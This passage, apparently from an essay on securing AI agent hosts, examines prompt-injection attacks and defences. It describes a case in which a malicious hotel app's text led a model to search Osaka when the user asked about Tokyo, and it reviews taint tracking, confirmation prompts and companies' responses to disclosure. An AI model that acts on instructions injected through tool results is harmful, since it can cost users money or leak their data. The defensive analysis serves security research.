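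A host can treat tool calls in much the same way. If it can check what the model tries to do after reading the hotel app's note, it doesn't need to know whether the note is honest. The Model Context Protocol maintainers recommend putting the defence in the host for this reason. Once a tool has returned outside content, the host can treat the session as tainted and require approval for riskier calls. It could also block tools that contact outsiders once the session has used private data. The maintainers advise developers to keep guarantees in "deterministic controls", meaning code that gives the same answer every time.

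In Wang, Jha and Lin's first attack, the user asked about Tokyo, but a malicious app led the model to search for hotels in Osaka. A host could require the city in a hotel search to appear in the user's own messages. Since "Osaka" doesn't appear there, ordinary code would block the search, however persuasive the app's text was. The rule would be less useful if the user had asked for hotels near the best viewpoint in Japan, because the city would then have to come from the attractions app.

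Wang, Jha and Lin are therefore right that no known method can guarantee the safety of free text that returns to a model. But a host can still limit what the model can do with that text. CaMeL and FIDES already check tool calls with ordinary code, so the way models read text can't be the main reason that hosts lack a shared rule.

### Confirmation prompts

A host could avoid many difficult decisions by asking the user whenever data is about to move from one source to another, as SOPGuard does.

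Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that a defence shouldn't depend on users' attention. They cite studies from 2007, 2008 and 2010 on browser security indicators, phishing warnings, and the prompts Windows shows before a program gets administrator rights. They conclude that people don't reliably notice or act on warnings, and that frequent prompts lead to less secure behaviour. All three studies are much older than today's agents, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't measure how ordinary users respond to agents' prompts.

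Their tests also provide some evidence in favour of confirmation prompts. Many of their simple injections failed because the agent asked before acting. But the researchers knew they were testing an attack, and a user who had already approved a dozen harmless requests might have approved a malicious one too.

Chrome's approval screen for debugging connections shows the same conflict between safety and convenience. Chrome asks again whenever a tool reconnects or the browser restarts, and it has no "allow all" option. Users have asked Google to let them save their approval. According to *When your user is an AI agent*, the Chrome team replied that it knew of no simple way to do this without giving other programs on the computer easy access to the user's data. The team has discussed three methods but hasn't released any of them. The request shows that some users dislike the prompts, but it doesn't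 show how often users approve them without reading.

Users tire of permission prompts, which is a good reason not to build a boundary entirely from them. But this fatigue doesn't explain why agent hosts share no fixed rule, because a host could enforce one without asking the user anything.

### Who pays for a boundary

A host that restricts its agent makes its own product less useful, but if it doesn't, other people may suffer much of the harm. In the attack on the hotel app, the user could lose money on a booking and the app's developer could lose customers. Wang, Jha and Lin point out that the host's reputation could suffer too. But users who thought the model had made a mistake would be less likely to report an attack, so the host would have less reason to look for one.

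Companies' replies to researchers who reported these problems give some idea of how seriously they took them:

| Researchers | Company | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Roesner and Kohlbrenner | Brave, Google and Microsoft | Acknowledged the report and responded thoughtfully, according to the researchers |
| Roesner and Kohlbrenner | OpenAI | Declined the report |
| Roesner and Kohlbrenner | Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity | Had not replied when the researchers wrote their paper |
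| Trail of Bits | Companies it doesn't name | Declined coordinated disclosure |
| Wang, Jha and Lin | OpenAI | Classed the report as outside its bounty programme |

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every company more than 60 days' notice before they published. The University of Washington's page about the study lists Firefox both as declining the report and as not replying, but the paper lists it only as not having replied. Firefox had less to fix than most because its agent could do little.

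OpenAI declined because the researchers hadn't demonstrated a complete prompt injection. But the researchers' main finding didn't depend on the wording of the injection, and Zenity later found injections that worked on Atlas.

The companies that Trail of Bits contacted declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a company agree on a publication date that gives the company time to fix the flaw. Trail of Bits therefore didn't name the products, so outsiders can't check whether those companies have since made changes.

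One problem that Wang, Jha and Lin report, the two undocumented settings for a message's priority and visibility, looks easy to fix. The researchers successfully analysed 806 widget scripts and found no outside developer using either setting. Removing the settings would therefore have broken few apps, if any, but OpenAI hadn't done so about two months after the report. Slow handling or disagreement about the risk seems to explain the delay better than reluctance to lose a feature.

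OpenAI also helped write the draft labels for MCP, and Google designed origin limits for Chrome, so these companies aren't ignoring the problem. The replies are too few to show that incentives are the main obstacle. A company might also decline a report because its bounty rules don't cover it, or because its staff believe the fault is in the model.

Wang, Jha and Lin connect OpenAI's bounty rules to the missing boundary. They say the rules have categories for attacks that steal data and for problems with a model's training, but none for one app interfering with another through the shared context. On the web, browser makers treat a script that reads another site's data without permission as a security bug because it breaks a rule they recognise. Agent hosts have no such rule for text from different apps, which makes it easier for a company to treat the same kind of interference as a mistake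 by the model.
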